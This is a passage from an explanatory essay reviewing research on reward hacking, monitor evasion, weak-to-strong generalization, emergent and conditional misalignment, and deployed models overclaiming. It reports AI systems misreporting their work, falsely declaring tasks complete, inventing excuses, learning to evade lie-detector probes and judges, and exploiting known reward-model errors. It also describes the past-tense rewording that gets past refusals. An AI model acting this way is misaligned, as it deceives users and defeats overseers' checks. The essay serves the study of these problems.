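The simple condition leaves out the correct programs, on which CORRECT is the right answer. Training rewards it there, and because the same weights produce the verdict on every program, this also makes CORRECT more likely on buggy ones. Bottman and Oblomkov therefore add a correction term, κ (kappa):

p̃r/b > 1 + κ, where κ = s × (W_o × c)/(W_t × b)

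Here p̃ is the success rate, weighted toward programs on which the model still gives both verdicts. W_t measures how undecided the model is on the buggy programs, and W_o measures the same for the correct programs. Each program contributes h(1 − h), where h is the probability that the model calls it buggy, so a program adds nothing once the model always gives it the same verdict. On correct programs, c is how many more points the right verdict earns than the wrong one. The term s is how much an update on a correct program changes the verdict on a buggy one, relative to the effect of an update on another buggy program.

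If the model is equally undecided about both kinds of program, c equals b, and updates spread fully, then κ is 1 and the threshold doubles. The researchers measured a similar threshold, near pr/b = 2.1, for both code models at the start of training. On the easier logic puzzles, s was 1.03 before training, so an update moved the verdict on every puzzle by almost the same amount, whatever the right answer.

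The optimists expect a penalty for caught misbehavior to spread to cases that look similar. Here updates did spread, but truthful uses of a verdict taught the model to use it falsely. The effect was temporary, because W_o shrank, and κ with it, once the model consistently approved correct programs. At pr/b = 1.25, one code model stopped calling any buggy programs buggy within 30 steps, but by step 100 it was calling 39 percent of them buggy again.

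When Bottman and Oblomkov removed the correct programs from training, the dip disappeared, and after ten steps the model called 92 percent of buggy programs buggy. But by step 30 it was also calling every correct program buggy.

### Whether honest work improves in time

The success rate p also changes during training. When p is below the threshold, bluffs gradually replace honest attempts, but the remaining honest attempts improve because the checker rewards them only when they work. If p rises above the threshold before honest attempts disappear, they become more common again.

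To test this, Bottman and Oblomkov ran a control that rewarded honest attempts at random, with a probability equal to the model's starting success rate, whether or not the attempts were valid. The average reward was the same at the start, but the model gained nothing by improving. The table shows honesty at the end of training on the easier logic puzzles, after 160 steps at pr/b = 0.95 and after 100 steps at the other ratios.

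| pr/b at the start | Paid by the checker | Paid at random |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0% in all three runs | 0% |
| 0.93 | 35% and 76% | 0% |
| 0.95 | 68% to 85% in four runs | 0% to 1% in four runs |
| 1.07 | 94% and 96% | 87% |
| 3.00 | 100% | 100% |

At 0.95, honesty in the checked runs first fell as low as 6 percent in one run and 48 percent in another, while the success rate rose from 77 percent to about 86 percent, which lifted the ratio above 1. The outcome at 0.93 was partly luck, since the two runs differed only in random seed.

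Models facing the same checker and the same rewards can also behave quite differently depending on their earlier training. On harder puzzles, Bottman and Oblomkov first rewarded a model only for proofs and lists that the checker accepted. They then switched to a reward under which the same model, without that first stage, fell to between 4 and 15 percent honesty. The model that had gone through the first stage stayed at least 67 percent honest in all three runs.

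In these results, checking not only catches misbehavior but also rewards the policy for getting better at the honest alternative, an effect that the argument over predicting raters tends to leave out. A rater who only penalizes invented references gives the assistant no reason to get better at finding real ones. If she also confirms and rewards real references, inventing them becomes less attractive over time, even on subjects where she catches few fakes.

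### Too much pay for the honest verdict

Setting r too high can make models worse at recognizing correct programs. At a ratio of 3, the two code models called only 45 and 52 percent of correct programs correct after 100 steps, down from 80 and 74 percent before reinforcement learning. Calling a correct program buggy can never earn a reward, since no counterexample exists, but the models did it anyway because the strong push to call buggy programs buggy spread to correct ones. At a ratio of 2, they still recognized 79 and 78 percent of correct programs.

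The effect was small on the logic puzzles, where Bottman and Oblomkov calculate that the reward could be higher before it caused this problem. The code result comes from a single run of each model at each ratio. Still, it shows that a high rate of reported bugs is not enough to establish that a model is honest. The equivalent for an assistant that handles references would be answering "I could not find a source" even when a well-known source exists.

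### What the model still represents after a collapse

A model that has stopped giving the honest verdict might have lost the ability to tell the cases apart. To test this, Bottman and Oblomkov trained a linear probe on a model's internal activity before reinforcement learning and then kept the probe fixed. In ten models whose honesty on the easier puzzles had collapsed, the probe still ranked a derivable statement above an underivable one 92 to 99 percent of the time, so the models' internal activity still distinguished the two. However, the scores had all moved toward "derivable", so at its original cutoff the probe misclassified 55 to 98 percent of the underivable statements.

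These models represented the truth in an accessible form, as optimists suggest models may already do, and training still taught them to give the false verdict. An accessible representation makes honesty easier to learn, but it doesn't make honesty earn more reward. The finding comes from one kind of puzzle and from probes that read the model at a single position in the text. It also doesn't show that the model represents its answer as deliberately false, because a model that had learned to give the rewarded verdict every time could leave its older representation of the truth unused.

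### Misses with a pattern and misses without one

The lie detector's misses were similar enough for a policy to find them. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, tested how much such patterns matter by comparing real checkers with simulated ones that made random errors. They trained Qwen3-4B on difficult programming problems with a loophole that let the model replace the tests meant to grade its program. A checker reviewed each answer, and the model lost points if the checker flagged the answer as cheating.

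One real checker was a probe, and another was a larger language model that read the answer. The simulated checkers reversed the true label at random, often enough to be 90, 70 or 50 percent accurate. With the real checkers, the model still learned to cheat in most runs. The simulated checkers with 90 and 70 percent accuracy matched or beat real ones of equal or higher accuracy, both in preventing cheating and in preserving the model's ability to solve the problems.

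These experiments give the most direct evidence on whether predictable misses matter. When a checker's errors are random, no kind of cheating is safer than another, so the policy can't learn to favor one. With the 90 percent accurate checker, Wong and colleagues estimate that cheating earned about 0.8 points on average and an honest attempt about 1.25. A real checker with the same accuracy can be far weaker, because a policy can concentrate on the kinds of cheating the checker misses.

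The policies first evaded the probe by cheating in ways that it had missed from the start. Their internal activity shifted only after cheating had become common, and the probe then scored the same kind of answer lower. The pessimists would expect this order, because the first way of evading the probe was easier than the second.

The cues were less clear with the language-model judge. Answers with explanations or justifications were somewhat more likely to escape it, and they became more common during training. But none of the features the researchers list correlated with the judge's accuracy by more than 0.12 (1 would be perfect), so none of them alone explains the evasion. The policy may have combined many weak cues or used one that the researchers didn't measure.

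Switching to a different judge recovered only part of the lost accuracy. In three runs, the accuracy of the judge used in training dropped by 43 percent, while that of three other language models not used in training dropped by 30 to 34 percent. These models evidently shared many of the training judge's weaknesses, although Wong and colleagues caution that stronger judges or better instructions might have done better. When the researchers trained against more capable judges directly, those judges resisted evasion better, even though all the judges had performed about equally well in tests before training.

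Another of their tasks resembles the example of invented references. The model wrote short biographies and earned points for the number of facts, their accuracy and the quality of the writing. It learned to add false details because it gained more points for the extra facts than it lost for inaccuracy. A probe that caught 68 percent of such cases in its training data caught only about 30 percent of those that arose during reinforcement learning. The model may have learned to evade the probe, or the probe may have worked less well on new material. A more capable language-model judge, set to flag answers more readily, completely stopped the model from adding false details.

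Stronger penalties reduced cheating on the programming problems but were associated with larger shifts in the activity that the probe read. When Wong and colleagues dropped flagged answers from training instead of penalizing them, those shifts disappeared, though models still cheated in ways that the probe already missed. These results come from one small model.

### Catch rate, payoff and exploration in one comparison

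Suppose misbehavior earns u points when the checker misses it and loses v points when the checker catches it, while an honest attempt succeeds with probability p and then earns r. With a catch rate of c, misbehavior pays when:

(1 − c)u − cv > pr

In Cundy and Gleave's experiment, u is 2, v is 1 and the truth always earns a reward of 1, so lying has a higher expected reward than telling the truth only if the catch rate is below one third. For Bottman and Oblomkov's bluffs, c is zero and u is b, so the condition becomes b > pr. The earlier break-even rate of 25 percent for invented references comes from the same formula.

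This comparison uses the catch rate for the misbehavior the policy settles on, which can be much lower than the checker's average. Exploration gives the policy a chance to find misbehavior that the checker rarely catches. Under GRPO, the policy found lies that a detector with a 70 percent catch rate almost never caught, but under DPO it mostly did not. A strong KL penalty keeps the policy from reaching many of these cases, and if the checker's errors are random, there are no such cases to find. The optimists' argument is strongest when exploration is limited, the KL penalty is strong, or the checker's errors are random.

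How often honest attempts succeed also affects whether a model learns to cheat. When Wong and colleagues gave the model easier programming problems, which raised its honest success rate, 60 percent of runs without a checker learned to cheat, compared with 100 percent on the hard problems. This fits Bottman and Oblomkov's condition, in which a higher success rate favors honesty. A checker that catches a modest share of misbehavior can still produce an honest model if honest work earns enough reward, and even a very accurate checker may fail if the model can rarely succeed honestly.

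### Whether people are easier to predict than these checkers

Artificial checkers are easier to predict than human raters in some ways. They apply the same function to every answer, so a policy can learn from many thousands of consistent verdicts, whereas human raters get tired and disagree with one another. The detector in the lie experiments had also learned from the activity of the same model that the researchers then trained, which might have made the detector's weaknesses unusually easy to exploit.

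In other ways, a probe's errors are harder to predict than a human rater's. The text of an answer doesn't directly show what a probe will react to. A policy that learned from human writing could start with a fair idea of which mistakes people overlook, but it would have to discover a probe's errors by trial and error.

An artificial checker can also behave differently on unfamiliar material. When Hollinsworth and colleagues trained the detector on a different dataset and set it to catch 90 percent of lies, the version that read the activity of Qwen models flagged over 30 percent of truthful answers. Frequent false alarms can undermine honesty. Cundy and Gleave tested a version of their method that penalized every flagged answer without further review. They point out that the reward model learns what the detector reacts to from penalties on truthful answers, and in early tests lying increased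 again at the highest catch rates. Hollinsworth and colleagues later found that this version worked about as well as the original, even with many false alarms.

In ordinary RLHF, the reward model is an artificial checker trained on human judgments, so the policy faces both kinds of checker at once. The reward model misses what raters commonly miss, but more consistently than they do, which makes these blind spots easier for the policy to find.

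## Tests of whether a learned correction spreads beyond the cases that were caught

If penalizing a model for inventing medical papers also stops it from inventing local history books, it matters much less how easily it could have learned which inventions raters miss. Several research groups have tested whether corrections spread this way by leaving part of a model's behavior uncorrected, or labeling it wrongly, and then measuring how the model behaves on that part.

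### Strong models with weak supervisors

In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, an OpenAI study, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) used a small language model in place of a fallible rater. They fine-tuned the small model on correct answers and had it label new questions, sometimes incorrectly. They then fine-tuned a larger model, the student, on those labels. To find out how well the student could do, they also fine-tuned another copy of the larger model on correct answers. All the models belonged to the GPT-4 family, and the largest took roughly ten million times as much pretraining computation as the smallest.

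They scored each student by how much of the gap in performance it recovered:

share recovered = (student's accuracy − supervisor's accuracy) / (accuracy with correct labels − supervisor's accuracy)

If the supervisor is right 60 percent of the time and the student reaches 75 percent but could have reached 90, the student has recovered half the gap between 60 and 90. A student that copied every label, mistakes included, would recover none of it.

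| Task | Share of the gap recovered | Effect of a larger student |
|---|---|---|
| 22 language benchmarks | Over 20%, and often over 50% for the largest students | Rises |
| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the smallest supervisors, over 40% when the two models are close in size | Falls |
| Predicting which chatbot answer people prefer | About 10%, almost never above 20% | Little change |

Students did better than their supervisors almost everywhere, so what they learned extended to cases that the supervisor got wrong. The result was weakest on the last task, the one a reward model performs in RLHF. A reward model that recovers a tenth of the gap keeps most of its supervisor's shortcomings. Burns and colleagues did not train a policy against these reward models, so the experiment does not show how far a policy would exploit the remaining errors.

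### Errors that the student can predict

The students copied some of the supervisor's mistakes, and their rate of agreement with it was often noticeably higher than its accuracy. But on questions the supervisor got wrong, larger students agreed with it less than smaller ones did, although they had more capacity to fit its labels. Burns and colleagues suggest that pretrained models may struggle to fit the errors of smaller pretrained models, at least with limited data. This supports the optimists' premise that predicting someone else's mistakes is hard.

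The mistakes also came late in training. When the student was much larger than the supervisor, its accuracy often rose and then fell before it had seen all the training data once. On the language benchmarks, stopping at the best point would have raised the share recovered by 15 percentage points, but finding that point requires the correct answers. With unlimited data, a student that only fits the labels should copy the supervisor perfectly, so the optimists' result depends partly on stopping training early enough.

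In an appendix, Burns and colleagues varied how predictable the supervisor's errors were, using linear classifiers trained on a model's internal representation of science questions. In one version, the supervisor used only some of the features available to the student, so the student could reproduce its judgments exactly, and the student did little better than the supervisor. In another version, they flipped correct labels at random until the labels were as inaccurate as the supervisor's in the first version. The student trained on these was much more accurate than its labels.

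Suppose 30 percent of the labels are wrong. If the errors are random, a student that always gives the true answer agrees with 70 percent of the labels, and no other rule can be expected to agree with more. If the errors all fall on the longest 30 percent of the questions, a student can match every label by giving the true answer to short questions and the opposite answer to long ones. Knowing whether a question is long then saves 0.88 bits per label, so if describing the exception for long questions takes ten bits, about a dozen labels would offset them.

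Burns and colleagues also ran a version of this. They flipped the labels of the longest questions, the shortest ones, randomly chosen ones, or those on which a well-trained strong model was most or least confident, keeping overall label accuracy the same. The students' performance varied greatly. Students began copying errors on the longest questions much sooner than they copied a real weak model's errors. When the errors were random, students often kept improving throughout training.

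In the most extreme test, Burns and colleagues made prediction trivial by adding a sentence to every prompt stating the supervisor's label and asking the student what it thought. On average, students recovered 0.2 percent of the gap, compared with about 20 percent without the sentence. The supervisor was as accurate as before, so the whole difference came from how easily the student could predict the label.

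A method that reduced copying in other cases did little when the prompt contained the supervisor's verdict. The method adds a training term that rewards the student for its own confident answers, even when they contradict the label. On the language benchmarks, with the largest student and the smallest supervisor, it raised the typical share of the performance gap recovered from about 25 percent to nearly 80 percent. With the verdict in the prompt, the average share recovered was under 5 percent, and results varied widely between tasks.

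Raters' errors presumably lie between these extremes. They are less obvious than a verdict printed in the prompt but far from random, since the raters in Hosking and colleagues' study missed many more errors in assertive answers than in cautious ones. Burns and colleagues also warn that their setup may give overly optimistic results. A small model's mistakes are probably unfamiliar to a large one, whereas a future model that has read a great deal of human writing will likely already represent how people err.

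### Correct labels on easy cases only

A supervisor might also be reliable on easy cases but give no feedback on hard ones. Burns and colleagues studied this case with chess puzzles, which have difficulty ratings based on how often people solve them. They fine-tuned models on correct solutions to puzzles rated below a cutoff between 800 and 1,300, then tested them on puzzles of every difficulty.

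The models improved on average, and the improvement often extended to puzzles rated 1,500 or higher. But on puzzles rated above 2,000, they did no better than models without this training, and sometimes slightly worse. Large models did better on the language benchmarks. Training on the easy questions alone often worked well there, though adding harder questions generally still helped. The correction seems to help on cases somewhat harder than those it was trained on, but less as the cases get harder still.

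A model may fail a hard chess puzzle because it lacks the skill to find the move, while being honest about a missing source takes less skill. But the chess models received no wrong labels on the hard cases. A policy rated by people who fail to notice most invented history books gets rewarded for inventing them, so it faces a harder test than the chess models did.

### Students and supervisors that make the same mistakes

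Later studies complicate the finding that stronger students copy fewer errors. In *Explanation, Debate, Align* (2024), a follow-up, students trained without added techniques agreed with their supervisor on 90 percent of questions at one end of the range of student sizes and 87 percent at the other. Agreement fell more clearly only with techniques such as the confidence term. But this measure includes agreement on both right and wrong labels, so it doesn't show how many errors the students copied.

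Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured whether two models make the same mistakes more often than chance would predict. Two independent models that are each right 90 percent of the time will both be right or both be wrong on 82 percent of questions. If they actually do so on 91 percent, they have covered half of the distance between chance and complete agreement, and their similarity is 0.5:

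similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Goel and colleagues refined this measure to account for which wrong answer each model gives and how confident it is. They then repeated the weak-supervisor experiment with 12 pairs of models on 15 datasets. Students gained more on tasks where they differed more from their supervisors. This makes sense if students improve on their labels by using what they had already learned, because a student that learned the same error as its supervisor has no basis for correcting the wrong label.

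They also found that models' mistakes become more alike as they become more capable. Language models acting as judges favor answers from models similar to themselves, even after adjustment for accuracy. For example, a Qwen model with 72 billion parameters judged a small Qwen model right 71 percent of the time and a larger Llama model right 67 percent of the time, although the Llama model was more accurate on multiple-choice versions of the questions (51 percent against 41). Developers who replace raters with a model similar to the policy may therefore get a judge that misses the same errors that the policy cannot correct by itself.

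### Narrow lessons that spread

Research on emergent misalignment, unlike the studies of weak supervision, concerns behavior rather than accuracy. It tests spreading in the opposite direction, by teaching a model one narrow kind of bad behavior and checking whether other kinds appear. Betley and colleagues, who discovered the phenomenon, fine-tuned a model to write insecure code when asked for help with Python. The model then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. Turner, Soligo and colleagues report in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* that experts surveyed before the discovery was published had not expected it.

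If a bad lesson spreads this far, a good one might too, as the optimists' argument requires. The bad lesson may spread because "behave badly" is easier to learn than "write insecure code but otherwise behave well". Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, looked for training schedules that would lead a model to the narrower lesson. They found no strong case in which a model fit the training data at least as well and behaved noticeably better elsewhere. Their search was limited, and a narrow solution could exist and still be hard to reach. But the dispute is about which lesson is easier to learn, and here that seems to be the one without an exception.

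Zhang and colleagues could also predict how badly a model would answer a test question after the narrow fine-tuning by looking at its internal activity on that question beforehand. Fine-tuning shifted the model's activity in similar ways on the training prompts and the test questions. What a model learns may therefore spread to cases it already represents in a similar way. By that reasoning, a penalty for invented medical papers would also reduce invented history books if the model represents both as inventing a source, and might not if it represents them mainly as medicine and history.

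Researchers still disagree about how robust the spread is. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) describes earlier findings of emergent misalignment across model families, sizes and fine-tuning methods, but it also cites work in which the measured amount changed substantially when a different judge scored the same answers. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that the effect was highly sensitive to seemingly minor properties of the training data.

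The *Mirage* experiments also suggest that a correction may appear to spread but depend on an incidental feature of the examples that taught it. At first, a small number of good examples seemed to erase the misalignment almost immediately, consistent with Clymer's expectation that a few examples can flip a model's inclination. But differences in response length explained most of this effect. Once the researchers evened out the lengths without changing the content, models could go back and forth between good and bad behavior repeatedly.

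### Bad behavior that waits for a cue

In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) give the strongest evidence that training can leave bad behavior in place outside the corrected cases. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on mixtures of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. They then asked the models eight open-ended questions unrelated to code, such as how to make a quick buck, with and without an instruction to format the answer as a Python string.

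| Share of insecure code in training | Bad answers, GPT-4o, normal prompt | Bad answers, GPT-4o, Python format | Bad answers, GPT-4.1, normal prompt | Bad answers, GPT-4.1, Python format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | below 0.4% | 22.3% | below 2.1% | 31.2% |
| 90% | below 0.4% | 25.0% | below 2.1% | 43.3% |

A small share of good conversations in the training data made the models look almost harmless in normal tests, even when nine tenths of the data was insecure code. The models still misbehaved when a prompt resembled the code examples, even if only 5 percent of the data was insecure code.

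The Python format has nothing to do with how to make money, so it works as a surface cue. In another experiment, Dubiński and colleagues trained models on recipes that contained a poisonous ingredient if and only if the dish contained fish. When 20 percent of the recipes were for fish dishes, GPT-4o gave no bad answers to the ordinary questions. But it gave bad answers 4.3 percent of the time when asked how to make a quick buck in the maritime industry, and 8.7 percent of the time when a user was bored on a fishing trip. These rates are low, but the model had generalized from fish recipes to questions about the sea and fishing, though not to the ordinary questions.

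In the experiment closest to correcting only what raters catch, Dubiński and colleagues first trained models on insecure code alone, then on up to 10,000 helpful and harmless conversations, as a developer might do to repair a model. Even after all 10,000 conversations, the repaired models could pass the standard tests and still misbehave when a prompt resembled the code examples, so the correction largely did not spread from ordinary conversation to code-like prompts.

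They also tested inoculation prompting, in which developers add an instruction to the bad training examples that makes the behavior acceptable, such as saying that cheating is allowed on this task, in the hope that the model will learn to follow an unusual instruction rather than to behave badly. This removed the bad behavior in normal tests, but prompts similar in form to the instruction brought it back, even when they had the opposite meaning. That is much easier to explain by the prompts' wording than by anything the model worked out about the people who trained it. The problem was smaller when the training answers came from the model itself or included written reasoning.

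None of these experiments used raters, and all of them explicitly taught the bad behavior in the cases where it persisted. This is closer to rewarding a policy for inventing history books than to leaving the inventions unpunished. If training doesn't reward the bad behavior in uncaught cases, a correction might spread to them more than these results suggest.

### Refusals that depend on wording

Refusal training can cover only some of the ways to phrase a harmful request. *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?* (2024) showed that refusals often fail when someone rewrites a request in the past tense, asking how people used to do something instead of how to do it. Refusals did carry over to other languages and to some encoded forms of text.

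The paper suggests that models represent the same idea similarly in different languages, while different tenses need distinct representations, which fits what Zhang and colleagues found about fine-tuning. If so, it may be hard to guess how far a correction will spread, since few people would expect a change of tense to matter more than a change of language. Training directly on past-tense examples taught models to refuse them, so the gap was easy to close once someone had found it. Developers can't fix raters' blind spots this way, because they can add examples only of misbehavior they know about.

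No published work seems to have re-tested the past-tense result on the models of 2025 and 2026, so it is unclear whether newer models still have this weakness. Some later evidence suggests sturdier refusals. *Introspective Coupling* (2026) used GPT-5 to write role descriptions meant to push a model toward refusing or complying, such as one about a homework program for children. The descriptions almost never turned an answer into a refusal, which the paper attributes to safety training that makes refusals highly stable. But they changed who was supposedly asking, not the request itself, so the result is weak evidence about rewording.

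*Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a model trained on questions that included some with no answer. Half of the training prompts told the model to say "I don't know" when a question could not be answered, and the other half did not. Without the instruction in the test prompts, the model's accuracy on unanswerable questions dropped to zero. This is weaker evidence against the correction spreading if training sometimes rewarded a guess in the half without the instruction, because the model then had a reason to treat the two kinds of prompt differently. Either way, the model had learned to admit ignorance when told to, and an assistant that admits it has no source only when the prompt asks for honesty would not help most users.

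### Errors a model had only read about

These results mostly favor cues over evaluator modeling, but few of the tests could have detected evaluator modeling. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues ran a better test at Anthropic in 2025, described in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They taught a model about its evaluator's weaknesses, rewarded it for exploiting most of them, and checked whether it would exploit the rest.

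They began with 522,670 computer-generated documents about a fictional Oxford study that had found 52 errors reward models make. In the documents, reward models give higher scores to recipes with chocolate, however inappropriate, and lower scores to advice to see a doctor. The documents also emphasized that users don't want these things. After training on them, Claude 3.5 Haiku gave an average probability of 90 percent to the right answers in a quiz on their content, compared with 42 percent before.

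The researchers then trained the model to exploit 47 of the errors, first on example answers and then by reinforcement learning. They removed from the examples any conversations in which the other five errors could have applied. Those five included a preference for legal answers that end by encouraging people to call 911 if they have witnessed a crime, and a preference for poems followed by an extra rhyme about the poem itself. The table shows how often the model exploited an error when it had an opportunity.

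| Stage of training | The 47 rewarded errors | The five unrewarded errors |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 23% | 17% |
| After reading the documents | 21% | 20% |
| After example answers | 33% | 34% |
| After reinforcement learning | 37% | 45% |

Without the documents, the same training left exploitation of the five errors at 20 percent. A policy that had learned only which features earned rewards should not have changed in this way, because a reward for chocolate in recipes gives it no reason to mention 911 at the end of a legal answer. Reading the documents alone did not produce the behavior either. The rewards seem to have taught the model to do what reward models like, and it learned from the documents what else they like. This makes evaluator modeling easier to learn, because the policy does not have to discover each error by trial and error.

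Marks and colleagues identified a weakness in this result. Their filter had missed a few examples that exploited the five errors, and the documents might have made it easier to learn from those. They therefore skipped the example answers and used only reinforcement learning, and the model still came to exploit the five errors more. They had not filtered the answers in that stage, so an answer that exploited both kinds of error could still earn a reward for the rewarded kind. They think it is more likely that the model connected the two kinds through the idea of pleasing a reward model.

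A model could also have learned to follow a remembered list without predicting anyone's reaction to a new answer. To test for this, the researchers put a news article in the prompt that described a new preference, such as a fondness for the word "riveting", and asked the model about an unrelated article. Some versions attributed the preference to reward models, and others to mathematicians, academic reviewers or other groups. During training, the model became more inclined to adopt the preference when it belonged to reward models. This inclination also grew somewhat in a model that had never read the documents, and the researchers could not explain why.

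*Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) repeated the experiment with Llama 3.3 70B. Training with DPO again increased exploitation of errors that it had never rewarded. In the test with new preferences, the gap between reward models and other groups grew only slightly, within statistical uncertainty, compared with 11 percentage points in the original model. The replication therefore supports the claim that a model can act on what it has read about its evaluator, but gives much less support to the claim that it will also look for and act on new information about its evaluator.

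When Sheshadri and colleagues trained Llama only on example answers, it exploited the unrewarded errors less often than before. They suspect that their filter missed some examples in which one of these errors could have applied but did not, and that Llama learned from them to avoid the error. If so, a few accidental counterexamples outweighed whatever general lesson it learned from the rest of the data.

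The documents stated the errors outright, so the experiment was easier than anything a policy would face with human raters. No study describes exactly which invented references a given group of raters will overlook. Still, the experiment shows that rewarding a model for exploiting some known weaknesses can lead it to exploit others.

One correction in these experiments did spread well. Marks and colleagues also penalized the model for revealing that reward models' errors influenced its answers. On new prompts designed to make it disclose this influence, the share of responses mentioning the errors fell from 39 percent to 3 percent. In the Llama version, disclosures fell almost to zero, even with two questioning techniques that the training had not covered. The penalty reduced only the disclosures, and both models continued to exploit the errors, which training had rewarded.

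## Reports on deployed models in work that is hard to check

If training teaches models to avoid misbehavior only where surface cues predict that it will be caught, deployed models should behave worse on work that is hard to check. A coding assistant would admit that a test had failed if the user could run the test, but might describe a half-finished literature review as complete. Evidence about deployed models is less controlled than the experiments, because companies publish little about how they train them and outsiders often can't tell which outputs were wrong. But it covers much more capable models doing real work for users.

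### Overselling on long tasks

Ryan Greenblatt's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (Redwood Research, April 2026) is based mostly on his own work with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. He found that the models often oversold their work, played down problems, and claimed to have finished when they clearly had not. This happened mostly on large, difficult tasks that a program could not easily check. Within a task, the models tended to skip the trickier parts, where a reader would not immediately see whether the work was complete.

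In one case, Greenblatt asked Opus 4.5 to convert a program to asynchronous code, which can do other work while it waits, and to make the program interruptible. The model wrote asynchronous versions of most functions, but the program went on using the old ones. It added no way to interrupt the program and tested nothing. The existing tests passed because they still ran the old code. In its report, the model called this an "additive approach" that kept the old versions for compatibility. When he asked directly whether it had made the conversion, it answered that it had not.

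He describes several similar cases. A model built a dataset of questions meant to require several steps of reasoning, but the questions gave away one of the intermediate answers. It showed him a neatly formatted sample without comment, then named the flaw immediately when he asked whether there were any issues. Another model reported that a task was done after its setup script had failed. When he asked later, its answer showed that it had detected the failure.

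These admissions suggest that the models had the information they needed to report honestly, though Greenblatt is unsure how available it was when they wrote the misleading reports. Asking a model about problems can also hint that there are some. When he once asked a model to look for issues where there were none, it repeatedly asked him which issue he was hinting at.

This is one user's experience, and he gives almost no counts, though he says Opus 4.6 cheated well over half the time on some kinds of task. He often left agents running unattended for long periods on work near the limit of their abilities, and he expects the problems to be much rarer when a person works closely with the model on ordinary programming. He also drew on the impressions of other people, some of whom found less overselling in OpenAI's Codex. He did not give the same model matched tasks that differed only in how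 easy they were to check, so the link to checkability is his impression.

### What the account suggests about training

Greenblatt blames reinforcement learning in which graders could not properly check the work. A model that tries a difficult step and visibly fails may score worse than one that skips the step without mentioning it. He calls the resulting tendency "apparent-success-seeking" and suspects that it consists largely of many separate habits that did well in training, with no single goal behind them. He sees no sign of deliberate sabotage and says that some of his examples may show a lack of skill more than dishonesty.

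The habit of stopping early seems to depend on a simple cue, the length of the transcript. Opus 4.5 often declared its work finished just before it filled its context window, the amount of text a model can take into account at once. Opus 4.6, whose window is five times as large, tended to stop early after roughly 500,000 to 700,000 of its million tokens. Greenblatt suggests that training may have penalized long answers or cut them off. A model can respond to this cue without considering who will read its report, though here the cue would predict the chance that continuing is penalized or cut off more than the chance of being caught.

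Another observation looks more like evaluator modeling. When an automated reviewer pointed out missing work, the models often invented excuses, such as time limits that didn't exist. They were much more responsive when a human user only hinted that something was missing. They may have judged that an automated reviewer would accept an excuse that a person would reject. But developers train models to follow users' instructions, and user messages look different from reviewer reports, so a rule based on the message's source would produce the same behavior.

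### Reflexes or the pursuit of reward

One early reply to Greenblatt argued that he had understated the problem, because everything he described would also fit a model doing its best to produce whatever training would have rewarded. An essay posted on the forum LessWrong in August 2026 argued for a different reading, distinguishing reflexes, which stay the same whatever the model learns during a conversation, from flexible pursuit of reward, which changes when the model learns that something else would work better.

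The essay's main example of a reflex is the stock phrases that many chatbots overuse. A user can explain that the phrases annoy him, and the model can agree and accurately explain why, then use them again in the next answer. A model trying to please this user would stop. The essay puts the problems Greenblatt reported in the same category, because they persisted when he told the models to avoid them. He instructed the model to overcome its bias toward stopping early, then added a checklist, and then a rule that it could stop only after stating that it had completed the checklist. The model sometimes stated this when it had not completed the checklist.

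The essay acknowledges that models also pursue reward flexibly. Its author notes that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated too often in tests by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, to receive a meaningful score, but had hardly ever cheated in the author's daily use. The author suggests that models behave differently when a task looks like a graded exercise. The author hasn't tested this systematically, but reports that models found narrow tricks when given a numerical score to raise, and produced better work when the scoring guide was presented as a description of what the author wanted.

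A researcher who had worked on the study by Højmark and colleagues objected that models from several developers do adapt to what they believe a grader wants. The essay's author agreed, and said the essay claimed that such behavior depends on context. Another commenter suggested that the important factor is how long a model works without a person checking in. Greenblatt's agents worked alone for long periods, while the essay's author mostly discussed software design with the model, which could explain why their experiences differ.

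If the habits are reflexes, they support the pessimists' claim that a policy can learn what goes uncaught without modeling anyone. Surface-cue avoidance predicts that a model will behave the same way when the rater changes but the cue doesn't, and a model that keeps overselling to a user who has said he checks everything fits that prediction. But the model may instead be predicting how the grader it had in training would respond. A user's complaint would then give it no reason to change its prediction, just as a student preparing for an exam wouldn't change her essay because a friend disliked the style. To separate these possibilities, researchers have to change what the model believes about the grader.

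A reflex to oversell that operated everywhere would also not explain why Greenblatt saw more overselling on some tasks than on others. Either something about those tasks triggers the reflex, such as their length or the absence of tests, or training has removed it from the tasks that graders could check. In both cases, the policy treats the two kinds of work differently, and optimists expect such an exception to take a lot of computation.

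### How often models overclaim

In *K-Bench*, Brueckner, Patel and colleagues (2026) measured overclaiming on real requests. They took the first message and any attached files from 178 sessions on K-Dense Web, a service that does scientific work for its users, and gave each request to nine models with the same tools. Three language models then judged all 1,602 runs. The judges could check a model's claims against a record of its actions and the files it had produced. They scored each run from 0 to 10 on qualities such as scientific accuracy and tagged any of 16 kinds of failure they found.

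Overclaiming was the most common failure, occurring in 31.4 percent of assessments. The rate ranged from 6.4 percent for one model to 68.2 percent for another. The table shows six of the nine.

| Model | Scientific accuracy, out of 10 | Assessments tagged for overclaiming |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 8.12 | 6.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 7.64 | 9.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 7.31 | 32.6% |
| Kimi K3 | 6.98 | 32% |
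| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 5.49 | 68.2% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 4.69 | 44% |

Brueckner and colleagues conclude that overclaiming doesn't track ability. Their best evidence is that Luna and Opus 5 differed by only 0.16 points in overall quality, yet the judges tagged Opus 5 for overclaiming more than three times as often as Luna. Across these six models, though, the more accurate ones mostly overclaimed less. The weakest model of the nine, Nemotron 3 Ultra, overclaimed on at most about 44 percent of assessments, but about 65 percent of its runs were cut off, which may have left it with less to claim. Ability seems to matter, but it doesn't explain some large differences between models.

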